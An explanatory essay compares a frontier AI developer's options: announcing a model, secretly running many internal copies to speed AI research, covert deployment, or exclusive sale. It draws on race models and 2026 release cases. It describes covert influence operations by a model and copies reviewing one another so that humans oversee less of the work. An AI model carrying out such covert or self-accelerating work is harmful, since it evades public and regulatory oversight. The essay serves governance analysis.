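# Announce, hold back, deploy covertly or sell: a developer's options for a highly capable AI system

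## What a developer decides when it decides on release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability any developer has reached. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When one of them finishes training a model, it must decide who will hear about it, who will get to use it and who will keep it. The Spanish technology site Xataka (2026) observes that for some years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, launching a model meant opening it to everybody. That changed in 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are arguing over whether to reserve future frontier models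 for internal use.

A developer with an unusually capable AI system has four broad options: announce it, delay the announcement while running many copies of it on the developer's own work, use it covertly on the outside world, or sell it to the highest bidder. Describing the choice as whether to "release" the system blurs these options, because the word covers several decisions that the developer can make separately.

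### Models, weights and access

A present-day model is a neural network, a program that turns inputs such as text into outputs by passing them through layers of connected units. The model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, images or code through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

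Training a model produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model or alter it, for instance by retraining it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The cost of the chips is a real hurdle. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta gives away, on one's own machines takes at least eight top-end graphics processors, or about $200,000 of hardware.

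A developer can deploy a finished model inside the company or outside it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) separates this from development, when engineers are still building the tool; a system in internal deployment already does useful work for its owner. In external deployment, the weights usually stay on the company's servers, and customers use the model through an app or connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API). A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, but it cannot undo this because nobody can recall the copies.

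### Four decisions in one word

A decision on release covers who knows that the system exists, who may use it, who holds the weights, and what the system is for. Launches in 2026 show how widely the answers can differ.

In three cases, far more people knew of an AI system than could use it. In June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol publicly but opened it only to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and gave access first to selected cybersecurity workers. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude in presenting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

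A developer can also sell products built from a system it has not disclosed. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, meaning smaller models trained on its outputs. Customers would not have been told about the large model. Disclosure, which means telling people outside the developer that a system exists or what it can do, comes in degrees. A company can admit to having "something better in the lab" without telling its rivals or the public how much better.

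A system's purpose can vary while everything else stays fixed. According to Xataka, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. Customers can do different things with that model depending on who they are.

The developer doesn't always make the final decision. In June, Anthropic took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using the models. The table sets out what a developer decides when the choice is its own.

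| Option | Who knows | Who may use it | Who holds the weights | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The public | Whoever the developer admits, from no outsider to everyone | The developer, unless it publishes them | Whatever the developer allows its users to do |
| Delay with internal replication | Some or all staff, perhaps a few officials or partners sworn to secrecy | The developer's staff | The developer | The developer's own work, above all building better AI |
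| Covert deployment | Insiders; the people affected do not know that the system exists or that it is acting on them | The developer, or a group within it | The developer | Acting on people, firms or markets outside |
| Exclusive sale | Seller and buyer; the public only if they choose to tell it | The buyer | The buyer, or the seller if only sole rights of use change hands | Whatever the buyer wants, within the contract |

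**Announcement** means telling the public that the system exists and what it can do, whether or not outsiders may use it. In a restricted release, the developer announces the system but gives access only to selected users. In a staged release, the developer widens access or releases larger versions in steps, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

**Delay with internal replication** means that a developer has a finished system it could announce, holds it back for now, and runs many copies of it on the company's own work. The term applies whether the company is holding back to finish its safety tests or to pull ahead of its competitors, and outsiders see the same silence either way. Some internal use before launch is ordinary. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months. Such use becomes delay with internal replication when the company chooses to extend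 that period and puts the copies to work.

**Covert deployment** is the use of a system on the outside world while hiding from those affected either that it exists or that it is acting. A deployment can therefore be covert even if the model is public. For example, a company could openly sell a well-known chatbot and also have the same model argue politics online under invented names.

An **exclusive sale** transfers a system, or the sole right to use it, to one buyer. Thousands of customers can buy ordinary API access at once, and none of them can shut out the others. Because weights are a file, a seller that hands them over can still have a copy. To complete the transfer, the seller has to delete its copy, and the buyer has to believe that it did.

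A developer can combine these options or take them one after another. It might run copies in-house for four months and then announce the system, or use it covertly throughout the delay and sell it at the end. Announcing and delaying are the only two it can't do at the same time with the same system.

### Two meanings of replication

Internal replication means running many copies of a system inside the developer to multiply its labour. On its own, "replication" usually means repeating a piece of work to see whether the result holds. A careful developer does this when it reruns the tests on a surprising new system, perhaps with a different team, to make sure that a high score was no fluke. "Verification" is a clearer word for such checks. Outsiders who rebuild a published model from its code and training details also speak of replicating it.

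The second meaning, running copies, matters more strategically because it changes what a company can do, while verification only shows the company what it has. A human expert takes decades to raise and train, and a second expert takes just as long. A second copy of a model needs only the chips to run it, and a company that has just trained a frontier model has many. If it trained on 100,000 chips and each copy occupies eight, as with the Llama model above, the training cluster alone could run 12,500 copies at once. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because a larger model would need more chips per copy.

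Stix and colleagues describe a much larger expansion, from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. On the figures above, each copy would have to do the work of at least 800 people. That is more plausible than it may seem, because a model can work around the clock and one set of chips can serve many requests at once. But this is a projection about future systems, and it does not establish how much research so many workers could do while sharing the same computers for their experiments.

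### The scale from closed to open

The older debate about release was mostly about how open a model should be. It began as a debate about publication, where the worry was that sharing researchers' code or models might help someone do harm. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that this framing treated a model only as information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on. A model is also a tool, and a developer can let people use it without giving them the design.

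Shevlane illustrates the problem with DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either could not generate any text or found substitute code online and could use the model in full. Withholding information could not separate good uses from bad ones. Shevlane proposed structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers, decides who may use it and for what, and can withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. In the table's terms, the proposal makes who holds the weights, who may use the system, and what it is for separate decisions.

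In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) placed release options on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged, hosted (through an app or website), API, downloadable, and fully open, with training data and code included. More open release makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and spreads power more widely, but it also makes misuse harder to control. The scale summarised well the choices companies were visibly making, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still includes a version with seven levels. Solaiman and colleagues amended the idea in 2025 because a component can be available to people who lack the money or skill to run it.

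None of these versions has a separate level for a system that nobody outside the developer has heard of. Solaiman wrote that at the furthest end of the scale, only a select group within the developer knows that the system exists. But she put such systems on the same "fully closed" level as Google's Imagen and DeepMind's Gopher, which the companies had announced but did not let anyone use. The 2026 version defines the level as one where users can do nothing with the system, and its example is Flamingo, another Google model that the public knows about.

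Whether a closed system is announced or kept secret matters a great deal to a developer weighing the four options, though it hardly mattered for Solaiman's questions. She built the scale from systems publicised between 2018 and 2022, so a secret system could not have appeared in her sample. When DeepMind described Gopher, competitors could adjust their plans and critics could ask why it was closed, which they could not have done if they had never heard of it. Kwon and Casper make the same point about regulators, noting that a product on the market produces user reports, press coverage and independent analysis, while internal use produces none of these and outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

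The scale leaves out much of what distinguishes the four options. A developer can announce a system at any level of access. Delay and covert deployment both count as fully closed, although a covertly deployed system may be affecting millions of people. An exclusive sale is fully closed to everyone except the buyer, who may hold the entire system.

### An imagined case

An imagined case makes the options easier to compare. A developer finishes a system that can do most of its researchers' work: proposing experiments, writing and running the code, and interpreting the results. If neither company changes course, its nearest rival will finish a comparable system three months later. The developer employs a few hundred researchers and has enough chips to run thousands of copies of the system. The weights are on its own servers. Nobody outside the company knows that the system exists, and the staff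 who have tested it disagree about whether it is safe.

Companies are openly working towards such a system. OpenAI's stated goal, which Kwon and Casper quote, is "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 20 researchers gave a clear answer about what AI companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. The sample is too small to settle the question, though the participants work in the field. Participants also named pressures against keeping models internal, including the need to earn money from them, employees who leak, and a culture of boasting. The essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts more firmly that the leaders of a project to build artificial general intelligence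 (AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task) will try to keep their success secret for longer than usual while the system automates their research.

A three-month lead is not long compared with the industry's usual delays before announcement. If the developer kept its system in-house for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the rival would have had a comparable one for three months by the time of the announcement. By the same essay's guess, three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when the public hears of it, so an ordinary delay could use up the whole lead.

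The developer in the story would also not know that its lead was three months, because it can see the rival's products but not the rival's best internal model. The difference between the two, called the internal–external gap, is as hidden from competitors as from anyone else. A rival whose products look nine months behind might have an internal model that is only three months behind, or one that is already ahead but unannounced.

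## Announcing the system publicly

If the developer announced the system, the rival in the imagined case would learn that it is behind, and everyone else would learn that a system can do most of an AI researcher's work. The other effects would depend on what the developer offered along with the news.

A developer can announce a system and release it to the public, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, or restrict access to it, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software. A developer can also announce only the system's results, such as a mathematical proof, without letting outsiders use the system.

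General access lets thousands of strangers probe the system, and some of them will publish its failures. Under restricted access, only users the developer has chosen can do so, under contracts the developer writes. If the developer publishes only results, outsiders learn much less. Mathematicians can check a published proof line by line, but they can't learn from it how many attempts failed, how much a person helped, or how the system would respond to a dangerous request. Announcing only results can therefore establish that a system is capable without showing whether it is safe.

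### The case for announcing

The argument from outside scrutiny assumes that insiders misjudge how safe their own system is and that outsiders would catch some of the errors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to accept the first assumption in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He points out that a team gets plenty of objective feedback on whether its system works but much less on whether it is safe, so optimism has more room to distort beliefs about safety. He also gives the counterargument that outsiders who can study a system can help make it more powerful too.

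The second premise is the weak one when a developer announces a system without giving critics access to it. Critics can then ask questions about the system, but they can't find its faults without using it. A developer can also arrange scrutiny without publicity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report it published with Mythos Preview, describes tests by outside groups, including government organisations, whose findings went into the company's risk assessment. Those groups needed access to the model, but they could have done the same work if Anthropic had never announced it.

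The case for announcing a system to give people time to prepare depends on how soon rivals could build a similar one. If nobody else could do so for ten years, silence would protect people better than a warning. However, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other developers to release models with similar powers in six to 18 months, and he said the security industry needed to know.

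For an announcement to help, defenders must also be able to use the time it gives them. In cybersecurity they can, because attackers can't exploit a flaw after a company has patched it. With other capabilities, defenders have less to fix. A government that hears AI research is about to speed up can hire experts, draft rules and revise its forecasts, but it has no equivalent of a software patch. Bostrom expects this kind of foresight to bring diffuse benefits, including more investment in controlling AI if the danger turns out to be real.

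The remaining arguments concern the developer's own interests. Bostrom notes that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, and that the most capable young researchers have the most to gain from showing their work. Safety practices can attract staff too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who writes that many of the company's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. This probably does push competitors to copy the practice, but thezvi points out that candidates who want a job have good reason to praise whatever the employer is proud of, which weakens the evidence.

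Revenue is a reason to give the public access when announcing the system. Publishing results without access brings in no customers, though it may impress investors. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports Amodei saying that Anthropic had an early Claude before ChatGPT came out and held it back, a choice he called "very commercially expensive". An announcement earns trust if outsiders can check it, but a developer that publishes only its successes is mostly asking them to take its word.

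### The case against announcing

Publishing a system's scores shows criminals and intelligence services that it is worth stealing. General access adds a second risk, because competitors can train their own models on the system's answers. Both risks are current. Xataka reports that OpenAI recently broke up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which OpenAI attributed partly to people linked to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Restricting access reduces the second risk but doesn't conceal that the system is worth stealing.

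Secrecy is a weak defence against theft. A state that can break into a frontier developer probably has other ways of learning what the developer has built, and word of Mythos leaked before Anthropic announced it. An announcement mainly alerts thieves who weren't already watching, and they are presumably less capable.

Announcing a system can also prompt the government to intervene. Bostrom argues that openness about capabilities could make nationalisation more likely, because a government would see when and where to step in. Publishing the code has the opposite effect, since it spreads the technology so widely that little is left to seize. An ordinary announcement reveals the capability but leaves the weights in one place, so it exposes the developer to intervention without that protection. By May, the announcement of Mythos appeared to have made the Trump administration rethink its stance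 on AI regulation, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The government order in June kept Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. Shareholders may see such intervention as a drawback of announcing, while people who think elected governments should have a say over these systems would see it as a benefit.

The most serious objection to announcing the system is that proof that it works spurs rivals. A competitor that doesn't know which approach will work has to spread its money over several, and an announcement lets it concentrate on the one that worked. The announcement also gives the competitor's managers a reason to hurry.

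One reply to the concern that announcing a system would speed up a race is that the leading developers are already hurrying. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios had reported that OpenAI and other large companies were working on models with similar abilities. Another reply is that one company's silence doesn't stop the others. Amodei says Anthropic withheld the early Claude in 2022 because it feared starting an arms race. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT, which set off the race. Anthropic's fear was therefore reasonable, but its restraint could delay the race only until a competitor launched something.

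### Bostrom on openness, soon and later

Bostrom examines whether the world would be better off if AI developers shared more. He uses "openness" mostly to mean publishing code, algorithms and ideas promptly, but he treats openness about capabilities, safety methods and goals separately because the effects differ.

He finds the short-run case for sharing straightforward. Code costs almost nothing to copy, so publishing it lets more people use what already exists. The gain from more sharing was small when he wrote, because companies were already publishing so much.

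Over a period long enough for new research to pay off, the effect of openness on progress is less clear. A company that can't keep its ideas to itself has less reason to pay for new ones. It still has some reason to, because copying takes rivals time, doing research keeps its staff able to understand other people's work, and a free idea can raise the value of something the company sells. Bostrom can't say whether a rule forcing everyone to be open would speed up progress or slow it down. He guesses that a single developer choosing to be more open would speed it up, and he thinks faster progress is good over this period because its economic benefits spread widely.

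His long-run argument reaches the opposite conclusion. It concerns AI at or beyond the human level, which raises two problems: getting the system to do what its designers intend, and getting the people it empowers to use it for the common good. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their chips and data, so the race is closer. Suppose that making a finished system controllable takes six more months. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would lose its place. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that one of them will skip the work. The same pressure applies to any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

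A close race also makes it harder for one small group to end up controlling everything. In *Clopen AI* (2016), Krakovna calls the fear of such control justified. Bostrom also finds this advantage attractive, but he worries that many independent AI powers could not coordinate to prevent catastrophes, and he judges a closer race worse on balance for avoiding them. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today might disagree. Close to one percent of the population dies each year, so if advanced AI would save many lives, even a modest delay would mean many preventable deaths.

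Bostrom worries that sharing makes developers' capabilities more equal. That concern applies less than it might seem to a company that announces a model but keeps its code and weights, because a press release doesn't give rivals the algorithm. He says openness about capabilities has mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but might still intensify the race by revealing who is ahead.

### A model of the race

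*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a mathematical model of *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

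The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means differences in ability matter more than anything a team can gain by taking fewer precautions.

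Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning but makes disaster likelier if it does win. The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing its own. What the teams choose depends on what they know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses *s* = µ/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
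- If everyone knows everything, the best team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

In each case *s* stops at 1 if the formula gives more.

For two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is zero if neither knows its own capability or the other's, because both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own capability, a leader with 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster if it wins. If the teams also know each other's capability and the runner-up has 1.3, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3. At any higher level, its score would fall below 1.3, the most the runner-up could reach by dropping all precautions. The chance of disaster rises to 70%.

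If the runner-up had only 0.4, however, the leader could see that it was far ahead and choose complete safety. Public knowledge makes a narrow lead more dangerous and a wide lead safer. Averaging over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the two teams know | *e* = 1, µ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 50% |
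| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude, surprisingly, that information increases the danger. They also note an exception, shown in the last column. When ability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only about themselves.

A developer deciding whether to announce cannot achieve the zero risk in the table, because that requires teams that don't know their own capability, and a developer that has just tested a finished model does know. The relevant comparison is between teams that know only their own capability, where the risk is 33%, and teams that also know each other's, where it is 42%. Enmity has a larger effect. If openness built enough trust to halve enmity, the risk would fall from 33% to 23%, even with all teams knowing each other's capabilities. According to a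 footnote in the paper, however, secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It compares a world in which every team's capability is public with worlds in which none is, but a single announcement reveals only one team's. It also fixes each team's capability at the start, whereas a real announcement may help a rival catch up, which would make announcing riskier than the table suggests. Finally, it assumes a single race with one winner, but developers in 2026 keep overtaking one another, and second place can be very profitable.

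A participant in the online discussion *AI arms race* objects to treating safety purely as a burden, since a team may need some of it for its system to work at all. This is right about everyday faults. Customers will abandon a model that deletes their files, so a developer gains nothing by neglecting to prevent them. The objection is less reassuring about rare or late failures, because a developer can win the race before anyone sees them. The percentages are not forecasts, but the mechanism is plausible wherever companies believe that being first is very valuable.

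### GPT-2, the first famous case

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the largest version because it feared misuse, such as automated fake news. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

OpenAI's restriction on GPT-2 had failed to keep the technology scarce by August 2019, when two graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size. They knew what to build from OpenAI's announcement and roughly how to build it from its published research. This supports the worry that proving a system is possible encourages others to copy it, but GPT-2 was cheap enough for two people with donated computing to copy, and few organisations could do the same with a frontier model today.

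The Algorithmic Bridge (2026), a newsletter, attributes OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 to ignorance. Its author still isn't sure whether the decision was marketing, but leans towards thinking OpenAI was sincere. The article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* finds elements of a publicity stunt in both OpenAI's early releases and the handling of Mythos. It argues that a company has little to lose by creating a buzz before deployment while its model is ahead of its competitors'. The point about incentives is fair, but Anthropic had more concrete grounds for worry in 2026 than OpenAI had in 2019.

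### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

According to the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic began using an early version of the model internally on February 24, 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. On April 7, Anthropic announced the model, published the card, and said it would not make the model generally available, a decision its own safety policy did not require. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it wasn't making generally available.

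Anthropic set up a defensive programme, described in *Project Glasswing*. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), but Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so many partners may have paid little at first.

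Google builds competing frontier models. Whatever else the restriction did, it didn't keep a major rival from finding out what Mythos could do.

Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) that its roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It added about 150 organisations to the project, including power, water and healthcare providers. Engadget quotes the company's estimate that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

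Later that month Anthropic made the capability available to the public through Fable, the version with extra safeguards. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company still reserves the Mythos line for vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, who by November could buy it for $8 and $40 per million tokens.

So the restriction gave defenders a head start of about two months between the announcement and the first general release, or four counting from February. The count of flaws found is the best evidence that they used it. But the count is Anthropic's own, and someone still has to patch each flaw after it is found. The count also does not measure how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have found.

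Amodei has also written that Anthropic likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying Mythos, as quoted in the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported on October 21 that he had cited the four-month delay in defending the company's record. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), adds that he was answering the activist Nathan Calvin, who had accused Anthropic of simply wanting to win the race.

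This is probably true of Anthropic's commercial lead. Anthropic could have sold its best model in spring, and by waiting until June it gave up revenue and let competitors catch up in the market. But its own staff had the model from February, so it didn't give up its lead internally in the same way. Amodei also couldn't measure the lead precisely without knowing what OpenAI and Google had in-house. And he had a stake in the claim, since he was defending his company days before it filed its prospectus to sell shares to the public.

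Outsiders know when Anthropic announced Mythos, but they have only the company's word for when it could safely have released it. They also can't check an even more important claim in the system card, that the model's leap in ability came from human researchers and not from AI speeding up its own development. *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's admission that its most direct evidence for this is also what it is "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details are sensitive. External reviewers saw more, but the public has to rely on their judgment.

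Amodei has proposed a partial remedy. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it follows its stated practices. The evaluators could confirm a delay and the reasons for it. However, they would still depend on the company for access, and the public would learn only what they were free to publish.

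### Astra, Argon and restriction by capability

OpenAI and Google have since restricted models of their own. OpenAI limits the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September 2026, but offers the rest of it widely. Anthropic's comparison on its Mythos 5.2 page reflects this split, using GPT-6 Astra for general tasks and a separate "GPT-6 Cyber" for hacking.

Google was more cautious at first with Gemini 4 Argon. Xataka reported that the company picked the first users, all in cybersecurity, through a programme called Fairwind, and said that paying customers and AI Ultra subscribers would follow once the model had passed more safety tests. Almost all of the published results for Argon came from Google itself, so outsiders did not yet have much to compare them with. Google soon became less cautious with the Gemini 4 family as a whole. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With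 A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to AI regulation, it rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

In April, Anthropic restricted a whole model. By autumn, both Anthropic and OpenAI were selling most of what their best models could do and reserving the riskiest abilities for vetted users. The developer keeps most of the revenue, and the public can still test most of the system. This approach works only if the developer can separate the dangerous abilities from the rest and the safeguards hold against people trying to bypass them.

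### Announcing in the imagined case

The developer in the imagined case would find this separation difficult, because AI research is both its system's most valuable ability and its most dangerous. With general access, the developer's rival could become a customer and use the system to catch up. That would do far more to close a three-month gap than the news that such a system is possible. The developer could block frontier AI research in the public version, as Anthropic does to some extent with Fable, but the product would then be much less remarkable.

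A programme like Glasswing would also be less useful here. Software companies could patch the flaws that Mythos found, but no similar fix would protect the world from the effects of faster AI research. Outside testing would still be useful because the developer's own staff disagree about whether the system is safe, but it doesn't require a public launch.

The race model gives a reason to be cautious about announcing the system. The rival would learn that it was behind but could still catch up, and in the model, the leader takes the largest risks when its lead is narrow and visible. The developer would learn nothing in return unless the rival made its own announcement.

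But silence has a drawback that the model doesn't include. If making the system safe takes six months, as in Bostrom's example, a developer with a three-month lead can finish the work without losing its place only if the rival slows down too. It can't negotiate a slowdown with a rival that doesn't know about the system. The developer could make negotiation possible without a full public launch by briefing the government and the rival, letting outside testers in, and announcing the capability without offering access. Bostrom notes that some developers might prefer such targeted disclosure, though he also gives the democratic objection that the stakes are too high to leave the decision to executives and officials.

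## Delaying the announcement while running many copies inside

A developer that stays silent keeps its rival uninformed and has the system to itself. Part of any delay is innocent, because the developer needs to verify a surprising test score before telling anyone. Such a score can come from test questions that leaked into the training data or from a scoring mistake.

Verification of this kind can be quick. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with Claude on the problem, made his discovery late on November 15 and announced it on November 20. Checking may not have taken all five days, because he also asked Amodei whether he could announce so close to the company's stock market debut. A general-purpose system takes longer to verify than a proof, since nobody can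 list everything it might do, but a few weeks would probably be enough to rerun the main capability tests. A developer that stays silent for six months is either doing safety work or benefiting from the delay in some other way.

### How many copies the chips can run

When training ends, the developer loads the new model's weights onto the chips that trained it. Each group of chips runs many copies at once, and each copy has its own task and its own record of what it has done so far. Some copies propose experiments, others write and run the code, and others check the results for mistakes. Staff, or copies acting as managers, decide which changes go into the next model, which then replaces the copies that helped build it. If the cycle continues, internal replication becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same.

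The number of copies depends on three quantities:

number of copies = usable computing power ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per copy)

Suppose the developer has a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second but running at a fifth of that peak. The cluster then supplies 2×10^19 operations a second. Suppose also that the model needs 10^12 operations to produce a token. A common rule of thumb is that a model does two operations per token for each weight it uses, so this one would use 500 billion weights, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B. At 50 tokens a second, each copy needs 5×10^13 operations a second, so the cluster can run 400,000 copies.

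The earlier estimate for a cluster of the same size was 12,500 copies, because it was based on eight separate chips for each copy. In the new calculation, each group of eight chips runs 32 copies, which is possible because the copies share one set of weights. Doubling either the size of the model or the speed of each copy would halve the number of copies.

The formula leaves out memory. The copies can share weights, but each one needs its own memory for what it has read and written during its task. On a research problem that takes days, this record becomes very long, and a group of chips can run out of memory before it runs out of computing power. If each group had room for only four such records, the cluster could run 50,000 copies.

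### Why 400,000 copies are not 400,000 researchers

AI researchers learn mostly by training models and seeing how well they work, and these experiments need the same chips that the copies run on. If the developer used half its cluster to run 200,000 copies, they would share the other 50,000 chips for their experiments, a quarter of a chip each. A human staff of 300 with the whole cluster would have about 330 chips each. The copies would come up with far more ideas than they could test, so choosing well among the ideas would matter more than producing them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them in choosing what to work on.

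Adding copies also brings diminishing returns, because copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas and overlook the same mistakes. Some steps also have to wait for others, and adding copies won't make a two-month training run finish sooner. Suppose four-fifths of a project's time is spent on work that the copies can do ten times as fast, and the rest on waiting for training runs. The project would then take 28% of its original time, so research would move about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the copies worked infinitely fast, research would move only five times as fast.

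Human review can slow the work further. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. A developer could remove this bottleneck by letting copies review one another, but humans would then oversee less of the work.

*takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, a talk summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers several of these limits, including expensive experiments, the need to retrain models from scratch and diminishing returns to new ideas. It treats none of them as decisive, and suggests that AI able to automate all AI research might make software progress ten times as fast. Software progress here means every improvement that doesn't come from more computing power, and the summary guesses that it accounted for about half of AI progress over the previous five years. If computing power kept contributing the other half at its old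 rate, this speedup would make overall progress 5.5 times as fast.

### How a delay changes the lead

It helps to measure a lead in months of normal progress, meaning the time a rival would need, at its usual speed, to get to where the developer is now. Suppose the developer has a lead of *g* months and then works for *d* months at *a* times normal speed, while the rival continues at normal speed. The developer gains *ad* months of progress and the rival gains *d*, so the lead becomes

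*g* + (*a* − 1)*d*.

In the imagined case, *g* is three months. The formula gives these leads, in months of normal progress:

| Developer's research speed | After a 3-month delay | After a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 times normal | 4.5 | 6 |
| Twice normal | 6 | 9 |
| 5.5 times normal | 16.5 | 30 |

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei has written that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. If development ran at twice its normal speed, a six-month delay would therefore turn an ordinary lead over an American competitor into one as large as the American lead over China. At 5.5 times normal speed, the resulting lead would be larger than any in recent years.

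These figures depend heavily on the rival staying at normal speed. In the imagined case, the rival finishes a comparable system after three months and can then run copies of its own. If both companies work at twice normal speed from then on, the developer keeps a lead of six months of normal progress. But the rival can make that much progress in three months, so it is still only three months behind on the calendar.

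However fast research moves, a rival with equal resources that follows the same path three months later stays three months behind, while the gap in capability grows. Stix and colleagues expect automated research to create a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading companies are best able to extend their lead. That follows for the lead in capability, but not for how long a developer can pause before its rival catches up. If the developer paused for three months to do safety work, the rival would draw level, just as it would have before either had automated any research. To gain more time, the developer would need some further advantage, such as more chips.

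The rival may also use weaker systems to speed up before it has a comparable one. If it works at *b* times normal speed, the lead is *g* + (*a* − *b*)*d*. With the developer at twice normal speed and the rival at 1.5 times, a six-month delay produces a lead of six months instead of nine. Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick saying in September that his company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". If he is right, at least one major rival is already moving faster than normal.

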